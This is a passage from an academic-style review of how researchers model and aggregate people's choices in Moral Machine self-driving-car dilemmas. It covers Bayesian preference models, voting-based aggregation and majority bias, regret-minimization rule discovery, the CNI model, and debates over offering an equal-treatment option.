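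As a simplified example of this borrowing, suppose there is only one weight, on youth, and that it averages 1.0 in some group, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before a new member answers anything, the best guess for their weight is 1.0. They then spare the older person in two dilemmas where only age differs. Based on those two answers alone, the best-fitting weight would be minus infinity. Combined with what is known about the group, the answers give a most probable value of about 0.67, which is below average but still favours the young. In a more varied group, with a standard deviation of 2, the same two answers would lower the estimate to about −1.1.

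### How well the model predicted

To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers of 10,000 visitors who had completed at least one session. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people and treated each sample as a single group. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. They did the same with three simpler models.

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
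|---|---|---|
| Characters only | Each character and situational feature | One set for everyone |
| Shared weights | Abstract features | One set for everyone |
| Isolated individuals | Abstract features | A separate set for each person, with no link between people |
| Full model | Abstract features | A separate set for each person, drawn from a group distribution |

The full model was the most accurate, and its accuracy kept rising as the samples grew. The accuracy of the isolated-individuals model stayed flat because that model can't use other people's answers. The full model's advantage over the shared-weights model is evidence that visitors differ in ways that eight answers can partly reveal, even though age, income and politics had little relation to how they answered.

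The samples came from the whole website, so national norms don't explain the improvement. Data from a few dozen other visitors was enough for the program to estimate what a typical visitor was like. The test also covers only five more answers from the same session, so it doesn't show whether a visitor would answer the same way a month later.

Kim and colleagues also looked at how long people took to answer. They fitted weights to 22,451 answers from 1,727 American visitors, leaving out any answer that took more than two minutes. They then computed the probability that each visitor would choose to swerve in each dilemma, and measured predicted certainty by how far this probability was from 50%. On average, visitors answered faster when predicted certainty was higher. Psychologists have found that people are also slower in other two-way choices when the evidence is weaker.

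The fitting did not use response times, so this is a real check on the model. Kim and colleagues take it as evidence that the model is a robust representation of how people resolve dilemmas, but the result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. People could also be slow because a picture is crowded. Choosing between a man and a cat is easy, and the picture is also quick to read, whereas ten assorted characters take time to tell apart regardless of how one values them. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper, points out that choices can look random even when the scores are not nearly equal, because options can be hard to compare and pooled data can mix people who firmly disagree. Comparing dilemmas with equally crowded pictures would help separate these explanations.

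Kim and colleagues suggest using response times in the estimation itself, since a quick choice may indicate a wide gap between the scores. This might eventually help distinguish strong preferences from careful answers, because the choices alone don't contain this information.

### What the group assumption does to unusual people

The visitor who twice spared the older person still received an estimated weight of 0.67 on youth, so the model would predict a 66% chance that this visitor spares the younger person next time. The visitor would have to spare the older person eight times in a row for the estimate to reach zero, but a Moral Machine session has only two dilemmas about age.

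The model's inference is reasonable. Only about 2% of people in that group favour the old, so a member who spares two old people is more likely to be a typical member who chose unusually than someone with unusual values. The inference is correct for more than nine in ten of the people who answer this way, but the estimates miss the actual views of the rest. Because there are by definition few such people, these errors barely lower average accuracy, so a test like the one above cannot rule them out.

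The shape of the distribution also matters. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it suits a group whose members vary around a common view. If a country contained one camp that always spared the young and another that always followed the traffic lights, the estimated norm would lie somewhere between them and might describe nobody. With only eight or 13 answers from each person, the estimates for members of both camps would move towards that norm. Models that allow for several types of people, each with its own weights, would suit such a country better.

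Correlations between weights can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* (Hess and Train, 2017) shows that the family of models to which this one belongs allows for every kind of correlation between weights, including the kind that arises because some people's answers are noisier. If attentive visitors have larger weights on everything, the weights on babies and on pregnant women will be correlated even if nobody connects the two ideas. Correlations in $\Sigma^g$ are still useful for prediction, but they are weaker evidence about how people's values are related.

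The model also assumes that everyone chooses by adding up weighted features. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) describes this as a substantive restriction, because even a mixture of many people with different weights cannot reproduce every pattern of choice. Some researchers replace the weighted sum with rules. A visitor who thinks the car should toss a coin isn't weighing features at all, but the program will still estimate weights for them.

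### From many sets of weights to one decision

A car can take only one action in a dilemma, so somebody has to decide how to combine the weights of people who disagree. Kim and colleagues did not address this question, but pointed to the voting-based system that Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues had built from 18.25 million comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate weighted-sum model to each of 1.3 million voters, then averaged the voters' weights into a single set. They proposed that the car should apply a voting rule to the preferences implied by this averaged model. They did the averaging in advance because a car with failed brakes must act within a split second.

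Because scores are weighted sums, scoring an outcome with the averaged weights gives the average of the voters' individual scores for it. The system picks the outcome with the highest average, much as a utilitarian would add up everyone's satisfaction and choose the largest total.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the choice among most familiar voting rules does not matter. The option with the highest averaged score is an acceptable winner under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. This adds little support for the winner, because voting rules give different results only when voters disagree, and the model has already averaged the voters' differing weights into a single set.

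To measure how much averaging changed the results, Noothigattu and colleagues generated 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the system's choices with those of a Borda count, the points-based rule, over the individual voters' models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. For this electorate, averaging in advance produced nearly the same choices as holding a vote on each dilemma.

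Both sides of that comparison depend on the same individual models, so their agreement isn't evidence that the models are right. The system describes each outcome by 23 features, but the average voter supplied only about 14 comparisons. In simulations with 20 features, where the researchers knew the voters' true weights, 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct group decision 74.6% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 88.2%. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 may be too few. They expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters, and they recommend the group distribution of Kim and colleagues as a remedy. They also point to a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and the fitted models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

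Averaging models of individual people cancels out random errors but not errors the models share. For example, if the features omit something most people care about, the average will omit it too. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive a kidney, argues that aggregated preferences cannot represent a population if the individual models are inaccurate.

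Averaging also brings back the confusion between strong preferences and careful answers. Suppose three voters have weights on youth of +3, −1 and −1. The average is +0.33, so the car spares the young, although two of the three voters would spare the old. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that adding up utilities favours minorities with strong opinions. A weight of +3 may reflect a strong feeling, which some people think should count for more, or it may only mean that the voter answered very consistently. In the second case, the system gives careful voters more influence than careless ones, which may have some merit but is not a rule anybody chose.

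### Does averaging favour the majority?

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study a version of the system that scales each person's vector of weights to the same length, so that nobody counts for more by having larger weights. They find that averaging these vectors favours the majority by more than its size justifies.

Suppose that 70% of people care only about youth and 30% care only about lawful crossing, so the averaged weights are 0.7 for youth and 0.3 for lawfulness. When the choice is between a child crossing on red and an elderly person crossing on green, the two groups disagree, and the child wins by 0.7 to 0.3 every time. The 30% prevail only where the legal difference is much larger than the difference in age. For example, if lawfulness counted once per person, three elderly people crossing on green would outscore one child crossing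 on red by 0.9 to 0.7.

Feffer and colleagues assume that differences of every kind are equally common. The minority's share of the disputed cases is then a ratio of two angles:

$$\text{minority's share} = \frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

In the example, the groups' arrows are at right angles and the average arrow is 23° from the majority's, so the minority wins 26% of disputes. The minority wins a smaller share as the angle between the groups' arrows grows. The table applies the formula to a minority of 30%.

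| Angle between the groups | Disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 170° | 4% |

The outcome is worse for the minority if people misreport their weights to get their way. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always report weights that make the average exactly match its own preferences. In the example, the 70% would pretend to dislike law-abiding pedestrians, reporting a weight of about −0.43 on lawfulness to cancel out the other group. At any equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to a viral website had no reason to misreport their weights, and few would have known how, but misreporting becomes a concern if a regulator announces that the answers will control actual cars.

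When people answer honestly, averaging treats the 30% minority better than a simple majority vote on each dilemma, in which the minority would lose every disputed case. Feffer and colleagues consider replacing the average with the median of each weight, which is harder for an individual to manipulate, but find that the majority would then always prevail. They also consider picking one person at random and following that person's weights. This would give the minority its exact share and remove the incentive to lie, but many people would object to leaving such decisions to a lottery.

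The criticism also depends on how much people disagree. Feffer and colleagues assume, as a stated simplification, that there are two groups and that everyone within a group has the same views. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) examined 137 sets of weights fitted to Moral Machine data and found that they were similar. The angle between any two sets averaged 21° and was at most 54°. Five methods of combining the weights gave almost the same results. Of the 137 voters, even the one who agreed least with the pairwise decisions agreed with about 81% of them.

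This is only partly reassuring. Since there are 137 voters, each one seems to stand for a country, as in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*. If so, disagreement among a country's residents was already lost before the analysis began. And when Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features on which the 137 voters differed most, averaging gave the worst-served voter less than half of a proportional share.

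They also propose choosing the arrow that minimises the sum of the squared angles to everyone's arrows, instead of averaging the weights. With two groups, this arrow divides the angle between them in proportion to their numbers, so the 30% minority wins 30% of the disputes, whatever the angle. Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, each group will agree with at least its proportional share of all decisions in the long run, under the same assumption about which differences are common. A car that followed this rule would still have a single fixed set of weights that anyone could inspect. However, the proportional share is an average over many decisions, and in the earlier example the child on red would still beat the elderly person on green every time, by about 0.66 to 0.34.

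Whether a minority should have influence in proportion to its size depends on what it wants. The case for proportionality is strong if 30% of people care about traffic law, but much weaker if 30% want cars to spare executives before homeless people. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using any method of combining weights.

Developers of language models usually don't model each person separately. They collect many people's comparisons between responses, fit one Bradley-Terry model to all of them, and use the fitted scores to guide the language model's training. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the best-fitting scores rank the responses as a Borda count would. Like the AMCE, the pooled model can therefore go against the majority.

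Restricting the scores to weighted sums makes this worse. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that such models fail basic standards for voting rules. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, explain that the fitted scores can rank one option above another that everyone prefers. For example, everyone might save a 35-year-old parent before either a child of five or a man of 80. If age is the only feature, a single weight on it can put the youngest or the oldest first, but never the parent. Adding a feature for parenthood would solve this case, but richer formulas are not enough in general. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a proof that the failure persists even when the scores can be polynomials of the features.

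## Finding the rules behind the choices

Kim and colleagues chose their 18 features in advance and used the data only to estimate the weights. This approach can miss considerations that matter to people. For example, a model with no feature for parenthood cannot be used to find that people care about parents. With millions of answers, researchers might also hope to discover which considerations people use, including some that nobody thought to list.

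The usual statistical methods are poorly suited to finding the rules behind people's choices. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) point out in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* that even a simple description of the Moral Machine's dilemmas allows more than 11,000 three-way combinations of features. Significance tests rule out few of them, because with millions of answers even a trivial effect is statistically significant. Their alternative, *scientific regret minimization*, uses a neural network to show where a simple model goes wrong.

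### Correcting a simple model against a neural network

Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network to predict 15,226,477 answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Its 42 inputs were the number of each type of character on each side, the car's lane and the crossing signal. Nobody can read a moral principle from the network's more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, so the researchers also fitted a simple model that anyone can read. They then looked for dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, added that to the simple model as a new feature and repeated the process.

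It may seem odd to correct a model against another model when the real answers are available. The reason is noise. For a dilemma $x$, let $f(x)$ be the true share of people who would spare the group on the left. The share in the data, $y$, differs from $f(x)$ by random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $g(x)$ is the simple model's prediction, its average squared error against the data is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

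The first term on the right is the model's real error, and the second is noise that no model could predict. Researchers looking for a missing consideration naturally start with the largest errors, which are the ones most distorted by noise. Suppose 100 people answer each of 1,000 dilemmas and opinion is evenly divided on all of them. Chance would typically put the observed share about 5 percentage points off, but the worst of the 1,000 would be off by about 17. If the simple model's real errors were around 10 points, the largest measured errors would be mostly due to chance.

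Now replace the data with the network's prediction, $\hat f(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2 + 2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2\big]$$

Two terms that depend on the network's own error have replaced the noise. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the network is the better guide once those terms total less than $\sigma^2$, which should happen with enough data because the network's error shrinks. Nobody can observe $f$, so they assumed that the condition held once the network predicted answers better than the simple model did. This check is necessary because a network that copied the simple model's mistakes would satisfy the inequality and still reveal nothing. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, a shorter conference paper by Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), reports that the network overtook the simple models only with more than about 100,000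 answers, far more than a laboratory study collects.

The biggest gap between the simple model and the raw data came from a dilemma in which a car is heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 respondents, 99.4% let the four people die. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, with the same kinds of people against equal numbers of pets, in which only 11.3% to 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people. Anyone relying on the raw data for the first dilemma would therefore have tried to explain a preference for pets that probably wasn't real.

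The network's prediction for this dilemma was almost certainly right, but the formula's random noise cannot explain the gap. If the true share were 17%, a sample of 649 independent answers would hardly ever miss it by more than five points. The 99.4% figure suggests a recording fault, or somebody submitting the same answer hundreds of times. The network's predictions drew on many similar dilemmas, so this figure did not distort them. For the same reason, the network would probably miss a real exception confined to one dilemma, so the method is better at finding rules that cover many cases.

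### The rules that the errors suggested

Agrawal and colleagues began with three simple models. Their "Utilitarian" model gives each character a weight and adds up the weights on each side. Their "Deontological" model ignores who the characters are and applies two rules, penalising a side if saving it requires the car to swerve or if its members are crossing illegally. (Deontological theories judge an action by whether it respects duties and rights.) The hybrid model combines them, so that the value of sparing a side is

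$$V = \sum_{j} w_j n_j + \sum_{r} b_r z_r$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of characters of type $j$ on that side, and $w_j$ is their weight. The variable $z_r$ is 1 if rule $r$ applies to the side, and $b_r$ is the strength of that rule. The logistic formula turns the difference between the two sides' values into a probability.

| Model | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
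| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six dimensions of difference | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds of correction | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

No model could predict close to 100% of answers, because people disagree. Even a table listing the majority's answer to every dilemma would match only 80.4% of individual answers.

The hybrid model disagreed most with the network when a person was crossing on red in the car's lane and an animal was crossing on green. The penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal, so the model predicted that most people would let the person die. In one such case from the conference paper, 78% of visitors spared a pregnant woman rather than a cat. The simple model had predicted 41% and the network 80%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that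 favours humans in any dilemma between humans and animals.

The dilemma between the girl crossing on red and the elderly woman crossing on green was also among the largest errors. When the car was heading towards the girl, 66% of 11,554 respondents spared her, while the hybrid model predicted 36% and the network 67%. The researchers therefore added a rule favouring the young. Humans against animals and young against old are two of the six dimensions along which the Moral Machine's designers had deliberately made groups differ, so the researchers added the other four as well.

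Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, or by 0.8 in the conference paper, which used a slightly smaller dataset. The gain is small because the hybrid model already predicted people's choices well in most dilemmas. In the dilemmas that prompted the new rules, however, it had been wrong about which option most people chose.

Agrawal and colleagues infer that visitors were sensitive to these dimensions, although the site never pointed them out. The errors could also come from the way the hybrid model counts characters. It multiplies each weight by the number of characters, so it must treat the difference between five children and five pensioners as five times the difference between one child and one pensioner. If people's preference for the young hardly grows with the size of the groups, a single weight fitted to groups of all sizes will be too small for dilemmas with one person on each side,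 which are the dilemmas that exposed the errors. A yes-or-no rule about age corrects this whether or not anybody thinks of the dilemma as being about age.

Later rounds separated doctors and pregnant women from other humans, split the age dimension into finer comparisons and let every rule vary with the lane and the signal. The final model matches the network's accuracy, and Agrawal and colleagues call it entirely interpretable. But it has more than 200 weights, and few mean much alone. A dog has a weight of 0.333 and a man 0.339, but a separate rule about humans and animals adds another 1.034, so the two individual weights don't show how differently people value them.

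The researchers also used their own judgment to decide what the errors in each cluster had in common, and someone else might have described the same errors differently. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses software for parts of this process. That would make the method faster and easier to repeat, but the software would still have to choose between descriptions that fit the errors equally well.

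### Three patterns and their tests

A search through this many errors will turn up some patterns by chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore chose three of the patterns, registered their predictions in advance and recruited about 2,000 new participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

One of the patterns is called *criminal dehumanization*. On the Moral Machine site, visitors spared an ordinary man over a dog 66% to 85% of the time, depending on the lane and the signal, but spared a criminal over a dog only 37% to 56% of the time. In the new experiment, the figures were 81% to 91% for the man and 63% to 78% for the criminal. All 18 comparisons between the criminal and other people were statistically significant.

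The lower regard for criminals is therefore well established, but its interpretation is less certain. Agrawal and colleagues argue that participants excluded criminals from the protection they gave to humans, rather than only valuing them less. They base this on the fact that, even with a weight for criminals, the model needed an exception to its rule about humans and animals. Yet most participants in the experiment spared the criminal, so "dehumanization" seems too strong a word. A severe penalty for wrongdoing could produce the same choices.

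*Age of responsibility* concerns whether people excuse children for crossing on red. One comparison starts with a girl on one side and an elderly woman on the other, then adds an adult woman to both. In a weighted sum the two additions cancel out, so the answers should stay the same. On the website they stayed nearly the same when the girl was crossing on green or there was no signal. But when she was crossing on red and the car was heading towards her, 66% spared her if she was alone and only 53% if an adult was with her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people hold the adult responsible but not the child, much as criminal law often requires that an offender knew the act was wrong. If our visitor who spared the girl were only counting years of life, the extra adults would make no difference to his choice.

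The follow-up experiment is harder to interpret. Three of the four differences that the researchers predicted were significant, as was one of the eight comparisons where they had predicted no difference. But the supplementary table, as labelled, shows the opposite effect to the one found on the website. When the car was heading towards a boy crossing on red, 64% of participants spared him if he was alone and 71% if he was with an adult. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect really was reversed, and the tests cannot settle which because they detect a difference in either direction.

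*Asymmetric responsibility* concerns how people judge a pedestrian when no signal shows whether they are crossing legally. In the experiment, 14% of participants spared a man in the car's lane over a woman in the other lane when there was no signal. The average over legal and illegal crossings was 25%, so participants seemed to treat the man almost as if he were breaking the law. When the woman was in the car's lane, the figures were 55% and 50%, not a significant difference. The pattern was the same for overweight people and athletes. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people assume whoever is in the car's lane is at fault, but give the benefit of the doubt to someone they already want to save.

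A plain logistic model offers a simpler explanation of these percentages, since it would produce nearly the same pattern without anyone judging the man more harshly. Suppose that crossing on green raises the log-odds of sparing him by 1.7 and crossing on red lowers them by 1.7. His chances of being spared would go from 14% to 47% on green and 3% on red, which average 25%. The woman's would go from 55% to 87% and 18%, which average 53%. The researchers first noticed the asymmetry among the errors of a logistic model, so this explanation may be incomplete, but their follow-up test compared raw percentages, which cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

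All three patterns also come from pooled answers, and each person contributed at most a few relevant ones. If some visitors always spare children and others always follow the signal, the pooled answers may show interactions between age and law that are absent from every individual's answers.

### Building the separation into the questions

Agrawal and colleagues tried to separate the considerations in dilemmas that other people had designed. Psychologists can instead design dilemmas in which the considerations vary independently. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues did this in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) with the *CNI model*, named after the three things it estimates: sensitivity to consequences ($C$), sensitivity to moral norms ($N$) and a general preference for inaction ($I$).

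Standard trolley problems do not separate the three. A person who refuses to push a man off a bridge to save five others may respect the norm against killing, care little about the five, or simply dislike intervening. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a review of research with the model, gives the example of people with psychopathic traits, who tend to approve of such sacrifices. This is probably because they care less than others about doing harm, not because they care more about the greater good.

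The CNI model needs four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of a dilemma that Gawronski and Ng describe, a hospital director can stop a virus with a drug that will kill a student who has an immune disorder. The virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. In the other two versions, the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. The norm against killing forbids giving the drug, and the norm of care requires sending her home.

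The model assumes that consequences settle the answer with probability $C$. If they do not, the norm settles it with probability $N$. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability $I$. For the drug and the deadly virus, this gives

$$P(\text{act}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

The table compares two imaginary people. One is somewhat sensitive to both consequences and norms ($C = 0.2$, $N = 0.5$, $I = 0.5$). The other ignores both and leans towards inaction ($C = 0$, $N = 0$, $I = 0.6$).

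| Version | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Sensitive person acts | Indifferent person acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug, deadly virus | Acting | Not acting | 40% | 40% |
| Give the drug, stomach cramps | Not acting | Not acting | 20% | 40% |
| Send her home, stomach cramps | Acting | Acting | 80% | 40% |
| Send her home, deadly virus | Not acting | Acting | 60% | 40% |

The two people look identical in the top row, which has the structure of a standard trolley problem, but the other versions distinguish them. For instance, the sensitive person's $C$ is 0.2, which is the drop from 40% to 20% when the virus becomes mild.

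Measuring sensitivity to consequences and sensitivity to norms separately can reveal effects that ordinary dilemmas hide. In four studies that Gawronski and Ng review, people for whom being moral was central to their self-image were more sensitive to both. The two sensitivities favor opposite choices in a trolley problem, so a study using only trolley problems could easily have found no effect.

The Moral Machine already avoids some of this confusion because its program randomly varies which group is in the car's lane. But someone dies whichever option a visitor picks, so the experiment has no counterpart to the hospital case with a mild virus and a deadly drug, where consequences and the norm against killing agree.

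The CNI model's clarity also depends on assuming that the same three numbers apply in all four versions, even though giving someone a fatal drug and sending her home are different acts. Baron and Goodwin (2020) criticised the model in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, and the argument continued over several papers. In a later response with the same main title, they observe that people often read the "do" in "do no harm" as requiring action or direct causation. For someone who understands the norm that way, reluctance to act is part of the norm, so the model would be splitting one consideration into two.

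The method also cannot detect a consideration that its designers left out. A participant who thinks the student is owed special care because she volunteered to come would still receive scores only for $C$, $N$ and $I$.

### Following how people simplify

Both approaches describe patterns across dilemmas but reveal little about how a person gets from the features of a case to an answer. In interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, people described shortcuts, such as considering only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. A weighted sum cannot represent that shortcut because it gives a third dependent as much weight as the first.

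Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can. It assumes that people decide in two stages. They first simplify each feature, then combine the simplified features to compare the options. In the version closest to the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B still depends on the difference between their scores, but patient A's score is now

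$$S_A = \sum_i h_i(a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the value of feature $i$ for patient A and $h_i$ is a curve that the program learns for each decision-maker. A straight line gives the ordinary weighted sum. A curve that jumps once and then stays flat is a threshold, and one that flattens gradually represents diminishing returns. Cousins and colleagues also let one feature change the curve for another.

One example is a participant called P4, who chose between pairs of patients described by their dependents, the years of life they would gain, their drinking and their criminal record. According to the fitted model, having one dependent instead of none mattered a lot to P4, but a second made little further difference. Years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and past crimes hardly mattered at all. The model predicted 78% of P4's held-out choices, compared with 76% for a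 weighted sum, which did not capture the threshold at one dependent or the link between dependents and years of life.

The same narrow margin appears throughout the results. In a study of 15 people, the two-stage model and the weighted sum each predicted 90% of choices on average. In another study of 40 people, the figures were 90% and 89%. The two-stage model did clearly better only with five simulated decision-makers programmed to use shortcuts, predicting 89% of their choices against the weighted sum's 85%. In one of these simulations, a patient gained a point for having waited more than six years, and the curve the model learned rose at about six years.

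The simulations show that the method can recover shortcuts when they exist, but not that the participants used the ones it found, since a weighted sum predicts their choices nearly as well. The evidence for P4's threshold comes partly from the interviews, in which other people described similar rules. Cousins and colleagues say that their models still need testing with users, which could include showing P4 the curves and asking whether they look right. They also acknowledge that their assumptions, such as that the order of the options makes no difference, may be closer to how people would like to decide than to how they actually do.

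One person may also have several conflicting sets of priorities. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that a mixture of several rankings usually predicted language models' choices better than a single ranking did. Their mixture also split human Moral Machine votes into three parts, covering 59%, 26% and 15% of comparisons. But they had pooled votes from many people, so the parts could be groups of people who disagree with each other.

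### Does a person hold the rule that predicts their choices?

A rule can predict someone's choices even if it played no part in them. This hardly matters if the goal is only prediction. The neural network and the final model of Agrawal and colleagues are equally accurate, so either could be used to estimate how the public will react to a car's decision. But it matters when researchers want to describe a person's priorities, because two rules that predict the same choice in every dilemma so far may predict different choices in the next one, and because people can endorse or reject a rule only if it is related to how they think.

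More data of the same kind helps only when the rival rules predict different choices. The extra adult in the age dilemmas creates such a case, since it separates excusing children from counting their years of life. A further test could remove the reason behind the rule. Suppose participants learn that the girl knew the light was red and ran across for a dare. If they spare her because children don't understand what they are doing, fewer should spare her now. If just as many still spare her, lack of understanding was probably not their reason, however well the rule fitted.

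A rule that guides someone's choices may not be a moral priority, meaning a standard they think decisions should follow. If the account of asymmetric responsibility is correct, some participants would rather save the athlete and therefore assume that the overweight man crossed illegally. Few of them would defend that as a principle. Programming a car with this rule would bring its decisions closer to the participants' answers but further from their values.

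*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people become more sensitive to norms, as measured by the CNI model, when they think about their reasons before deciding. This leaves open whether their quick or considered answers represent them better. In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) extend the CNI model with a task in which participants argue about the conflicting moral views, to study their reflective attitudes as well as their choices.

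## What changes when people may answer "treat them equally" or "I cannot decide"

Visitors to the Moral Machine who believe in equal treatment cannot say so, and this could distort every weight and rule that researchers fit to the answers. To find out how much this matters, several teams have run similar surveys that offer a third answer.

### Adding an equal-treatment option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine found a preference for unequal treatment partly because its questions presupposed one. Visitors could choose whether a car should kill men or women, but could not say that it should ignore gender. To test this, Bigman and Gray surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. The samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, although older people were slightly under-represented.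 Excluding people who failed attention checks left 2,352.

Bigman and Gray asked participants eight general questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each Moral Machine attribute except species. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to a forced condition with two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

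The forced answers leaned the same way as the Moral Machine's averages. When people could choose equal treatment, it was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. On gender, 87.7% of the forced group would save women, but 97.9% of the group that could choose equal treatment did so.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so both figures should hold for the same population. At least 85% of people, then, would save women if they had to choose but would rather not choose. Nearly everyone favors women as a tie-breaker, though hardly anyone wants a car to do so. The forced answers are also far more lopsided than the Moral Machine's result for gender, probably because people had only gender to go on, whereas in a Moral Machine dilemma they could also decide by the lane or the traffic lights.

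One of the attention checks asked whether participants had been able to choose equal treatment. People who had no interest in that option may have been more likely to forget it, so excluding them could have inflated the share of people who chose it. This cannot explain the result for gender, because even if all 647 excluded people had been in the equality condition and rejected equal treatment, 64% of everyone in that condition would still have chosen it.

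A more serious worry is that equal treatment sounds appealing because it does not mention killing anybody. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray changed the third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

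In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided using only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This is strong evidence against the second car as a package, but weaker evidence about each personal feature. The question forced a choice between the two cars, and neither used age as the only personal feature, so someone who wanted cars to spare children but was appalled by the idea of sparing executives would have had to reject the whole package.

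Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment about race, which the Moral Machine left out. If it had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias. Nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars, so they argue that we should hesitate to draw the same kind of conclusion about gender or status.

### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accepted that how researchers measure preferences can change what they find, but thought Bigman and Gray's wording had made equal treatment too attractive. They suggested that an equally accurate third option would be for the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They pointed out that the less pleasant wording in the second study had already reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half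 the questions.

They also argued that Moral Machine visitors could have ignored age. The two outcomes in each dilemma differed in at least two respects, so a visitor who thought age irrelevant could have decided every case by the lane or the signal. If millions had done so, the average effect of age would have been close to zero instead of among the three largest.

Visitors were free to ignore age, and many plainly didn't, which is good evidence against the view that the age effect is purely an artefact of the format. But it doesn't follow that they wanted cars to consider age. To express a belief in equality, a visitor would have had to invent a neutral rule and follow it for 13 dilemmas, with no hint from the site that they could answer this way. It would have been much easier to let age settle a choice they would have preferred not to make. Clicking at random would also treat everyone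 equally, but researchers could not tell a visitor who did this from one who wasn't paying attention.

Awad and colleagues looked for further evidence in the site's nine sliders. A visitor could put the age slider anywhere between a baby and an elderly person, including the midpoint, and no wording made the midpoint sound better or worse. The data cover 585,531 people who moved at least one slider.

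Visitors' final slider positions confirmed four strong preferences from the dilemmas: saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. The dilemmas had shown weak preferences on inaction, pedestrians, fitness and gender, and the most common slider position for these was equality. The exception was status, where visitors' choices had favoured high-status characters but on the slider they tended to treat high and low status equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may reveal an implicit bias, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

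The sliders are a less independent check than they seem, because each one started at the site's rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their choices in the dilemmas. Anyone who left a slider alone would appear to confirm those choices. Only 190,862 visitors, about a third, moved the least-used slider. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the sliders that people had moved, and found the same pattern. But people who adjust a suggested figure often stop too close to it, so the starting point may have influenced even these answers.

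The sliders' starting positions would tend to make them agree with the dilemmas, so disagreement between the two is much stronger evidence than agreement. The result for status, where they disagree, is therefore more convincing than the confirmation for age, but its meaning is not entirely clear. The site asked how much each attribute *had* counted, while Awad and colleagues treat the answers as showing how much it *should* count. Someone who moved the status slider to the middle may have been rejecting a bias, or may not have noticed having one.

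### Equal treatment still leaves a car with a decision

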